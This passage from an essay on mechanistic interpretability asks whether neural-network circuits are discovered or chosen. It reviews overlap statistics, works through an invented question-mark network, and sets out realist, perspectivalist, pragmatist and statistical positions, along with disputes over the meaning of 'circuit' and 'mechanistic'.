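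| Punzo and colleagues | Sample of phrases | Edges | 80–100% |
| Anani and colleagues | Random seed, unstable parts excluded | Channels in an image network | 97.3% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because overlap depends on the size of the circuits and the number of units. Two random circuits that each contain 3 per cent of a graph overlap by about 1.5 per cent, while two that each contain 70 per cent overlap by about 54 per cent. Coarse units also tend to raise the overlap, since two circuits can use the same pair of heads but connect them differently.

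Within these limits, the pattern is fairly consistent. Circuits overlap most when researchers keep the method and wording fixed and draw new examples, and less when they change the wording, the expected answers or the method. The animacy study used a single template, "The … was … by the", so its high overlaps fit with the agreement Wu and colleagues found within groups of templates.

Repeating a search shows whether the method returns the same circuit each time, but even a perfectly repeatable method may overlook other circuits. Chen and colleagues used the penalty to search for those circuits directly and found some, at least under a score that compares only two names. They could not add the penalty to Edge Pruning because of how that method controls the number of edges, so it is still unclear how different two circuits could be if both had to match GPT-2's full output distribution.

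## Positions on whether circuits are found or chosen

Researchers who accept all the overlap figures for GPT-2 can still disagree about whether its circuits were found or chosen. Philosophers have had similar arguments about other sciences, and interpretability researchers defend versions of at least four of the philosophers' positions. An invented network small enough to understand completely shows where these positions differ.

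### Two circuits for a question mark

The network ends each sentence with a question mark or a full stop. Part P becomes active when the sentence starts with a question word, such as "where" or "what". Part Q becomes active when a verb comes before its subject, as in "is the station". The network writes a question mark if either part is active. Circuit P is the network with part Q kept inactive, and circuit Q is the network with part P kept inactive.

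| Sentence | Active parts | Network | Circuit P | Circuit Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the station | P and Q | ? | ? | ? |
| The station is here | None | . | . | . |
| Is the station open | Q | ? | . | ? |
| What a lovely station | P | ? | ? | . |

Suppose an analyst tests only sentences like the first two. Both circuits then always give the network's answer, so they are equally faithful.

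These circuits raise three separate questions, about their causal effects, boundaries and labels. The causal effects are real, since silencing P while Q is silent turns the question mark into a full stop, and anyone who repeats the experiment will see the same thing. The circuit's boundary is not unique, because P, Q and the two together all match the network on the tested sentences. The human label could be wrong without changing the results of the experiments on P. For example, if P also becomes active on "Whales live here", it may detect the letters "wh" rather than question words.

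These questions need different evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that ablating a circuit can establish its effect on the tested prompts, but not that it is the only circuit for the behaviour. A label can also predict when a feature will be active on new text without describing what the feature does in the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the internal activity that carries information, from its content, what it represents. Here the vehicle is P's activity, and the content could be question words or initial letters.

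### Realism: the network has its own algorithm

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers can uncover. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network that handles new inputs well must have learned some internal structure. It calls the ideal account of that structure the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it also matches the network's activations at each layer.

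Both circuits fail this stricter standard. On the input "Where is the station", P and Q are both active in the network, but Q is inactive in circuit P and P is inactive in circuit Q. A realist can therefore say that each circuit is a fragment of one mechanism and that the analyst stopped too early.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science to support the claim that researchers can find such mechanisms. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Networks also predict new data well, so their representations probably correspond to something real. Likewise, if an explanation of a network predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions on those activations have the expected effects, the explanation is unlikely to be badly wrong. They suggest that a published account of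 how a small network does modular arithmetic may meet this standard, but acknowledge that other explanations fit less well.

The strength of this argument depends on how often wrong explanations succeed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate circuits match the mechanism and all 10 pass the test, along with 10 per cent of the other 990. Then 109 circuits pass, and only about 9 per cent of them are right. Someone who trusts a passing circuit without considering how few candidates are right commits what philosophers call the base-rate fallacy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a version of the no-miracles argument that avoids the fallacy, but anyone applying it to circuits still needs some idea of how many wrong ones pass. The XOR network's 85 perfect circuits suggest that this number can be large.

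Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the ur-explanation is unique. The no-miracles argument does not establish this, because two different explanations could both be approximately right. They accept that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts that person already has and on what the explanation is for. A complete record of the network's calculations is always available and proves what the output will be, but they don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. Hardly anyone disputes that those calculations are real, but there is disagreement over whether there is one correct way to summarise them.

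A realist can also believe in a circuit that has no correct human label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network uses but people cannot understand. They conjecture that few or none of these matter to how networks behave, and leave the arguments for and against this to later work.

### Criteria for choosing between explanations

When two explanations both fit the evidence, a realist needs some way to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a real example, in which two research teams published apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. They collect criteria from four philosophical accounts of explanation. The three they consider most important for choosing are simplicity, success on data that was not available when someone devised the explanation, and being hard to vary. An explanation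 is hard to vary if no small change to it raises

```
log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity
```

For example, suppose that each circuit in the question-mark network gives a probability of 0.99 to the answer it predicts and 0.01 to the other, and that adding Q to circuit P makes the explanation 8 bits longer. On the original sentences, adding Q doesn't improve any predictions, so it lowers the score. But on each sentence like "Is the station open", circuit P's prediction loss is about 6.6 bits higher than the combined circuit's. After two such sentences, adding Q reduces the loss by about 13.3 bits, which is more than the 8 bits it adds to the explanation, so circuit P is no longer hard to vary.

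On the original sentences, the criteria thus favour a smaller circuit, but they give no reason to prefer P or Q if the two are equally complex. They favour the combined circuit once the analyst tests more varied sentences. Simplicity also depends on how the analyst divides the network. If the analyst draws P and Q as a single node, the combined circuit has only one node, the same number as P or Q alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that counting entities ignores how complicated each one is.

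### Perspectivalism: the boundary depends on the question

The philosopher Carl Craver defends an intermediate position in his work on biological mechanisms. In his view, a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, which determines which parts belong to it. Whether those parts cause the phenomenon does not depend on anyone's interests. In the example, P alone explains the mistaken question mark after "What a lovely station", and Q alone explains the correct one after "Is the station open". The circuits have different boundaries because they explain different phenomena, but both boundaries follow from facts about the network.

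Williams and colleagues use this tradition to criticise the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". A biologist can treat a firing neuron as one part of a larger mechanism or explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Sparse autoencoders present a similar choice, because they return a shorter or longer list of features depending on how the researcher sets them up. Williams and colleagues suggest that different lists may suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. Researchers often treat the variation as a defect because they assume that only one list is correct.

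However, levels cannot explain every disagreement about circuits. P and Q are different parts at the same level, not a coarse and a fine description of one part. The same is true of the two subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2. Fixing the phenomenon may not be enough either. If the phenomenon is only that the network answers the original test sentences correctly, three circuits reproduce it. A perspectivalist can make the phenomenon more specific, for example by including that the network still works when either part fails. The circuit must then contain both P and Q, but a small change in how the analyst describes the phenomenon can then change the circuit.

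### Pragmatism: a circuit is good if it works

For a pragmatist, the tie between P and Q matters only if it makes a practical difference. A good circuit helps people predict or control the network, and it need not be unique. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that interpretability research be judged by its results on practical test tasks. These tasks would be chosen so that success brings researchers closer to their ultimate goal.

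The best argument for this position is that internal scores can be misleading. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a network's activations from a few features without finding the features the network uses. Some methods have also been useful without any guarantee that their results are unique. Researchers have made language models refuse requests by adding a direction to their activations, and have improved the play of chess grandmasters by teaching them concepts extracted from an AI system.

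Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. Researchers therefore have to rule out explanations that pass the test but fail in use. For example, some edits to a model's knowledge stop working when the question is reworded.

The same thing can happen in the question-mark network. Suppose an engineer wants to stop it from writing question marks. Circuit P predicted every answer in the original test, so she removes it, but the network's output on those sentences doesn't change because Q is still active. She now has a practical reason to look for Q, although a pragmatist can point out that she still doesn't need a general theory of what makes a circuit the right one. Joshi and colleagues also accept that different uses require different degrees of certainty. Steering a model may require only the right group of directions, while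 editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual directions within it.

### The statistical view: a circuit is an estimate

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the task, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem and that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. Once the analyst has chosen the questions, the permitted circuits and the measure of error, the network determines which circuit or circuits do best.

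On this view, a published circuit needs a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with a baseline, such as the same search run on networks with random weights. The paper demonstrates the comparison with probes that tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

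The test works for circuits too:

```
p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)
    / (1 + number of random networks tested)
```

Suppose the analyst searches 20 random versions of the question-mark network and finds no circuit as faithful as P or Q. Both circuits then have p = 1/21, or about 0.048. This is evidence that training produced something, but it gives no reason to prefer P to Q, and neither would testing more sentences of the same two kinds. As with the two-pathway network, the analyst can either report all three circuits that fit (P, Q and the two combined) or silence P and Q in turn, a test that only the combined circuit passes.

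One objection is that an analyst can choose questions that favour a particular circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes this and asks only that analysts report their choices, so that readers can judge them. It also exempts exploratory work, because such work generates hypotheses rather than testing them. This exemption covers much circuit research, such as Wang and colleagues' accidental discovery of the backup heads.

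### One word for several quantities

Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. Joshi and colleagues borrow the term "estimand" from statistics for the exact quantity that would answer a question. They warn that "circuit", "feature" and "mechanism" can each refer to different estimands in different papers. On the original test sentences, three reasonable meanings of "circuit" give three different results:

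| Meaning of "circuit" | Result |
|---|---|
| A smallest set of parts that gives the right answers alone | P or Q |
| Every part whose removal by itself changes an answer | No parts |
| The parts needed to match the network whichever part is silenced | P and Q |

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. A typical example is writing "the circuit" when the experiment supports only "a circuit". Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. They classified claims partly by their verbs, so some researchers may have meant less than their wording suggested.

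Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain in *Mechanistic?* how the field's vocabulary became unsettled. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image networks, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the most important pixels in an image. In 2021, his group turned to language models. Specialists in language processing had been studying how these models work internally for years and had held a workshop on the subject since 2018. But until mid-2023, most of the newer community's work appeared on blogs, internet forums and chat servers, and many established researchers did not know about it. Popular introductions to the newer field often started their history in 2021 or 2022, so the newer community sometimes reinvented methods that the older one had already developed and criticised.

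"Mechanistic" now has at least four meanings. It can describe research that identifies causal mechanisms, any research on a model's internals, work by members of the newer community, or all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that one popular guide classed activation patching as mechanistic but excluded a well-known paper that used it.

"Circuit" can mislead a newcomer in the same way, with less warning. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss "feature" and "illusion" as disputed terms, but not "circuit". They define circuits as groups of components that closely reproduce a model's performance on a narrow task, and cite both *Zoom In* and Wang and colleagues, but *Zoom In* defined a circuit without mentioning a task. A newcomer who relies on the later definition may assume that the circuits in *Zoom In* passed a test of faithfulness, which its definition did not require. Someone who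 starts with *Zoom In* may expect the edges returned by ACDC to have weights that a person can read. Either reader could also mistake a difference in definitions for a contradiction, for example if one paper reports that P is the circuit for question marks and another reports that removing P has no effect.
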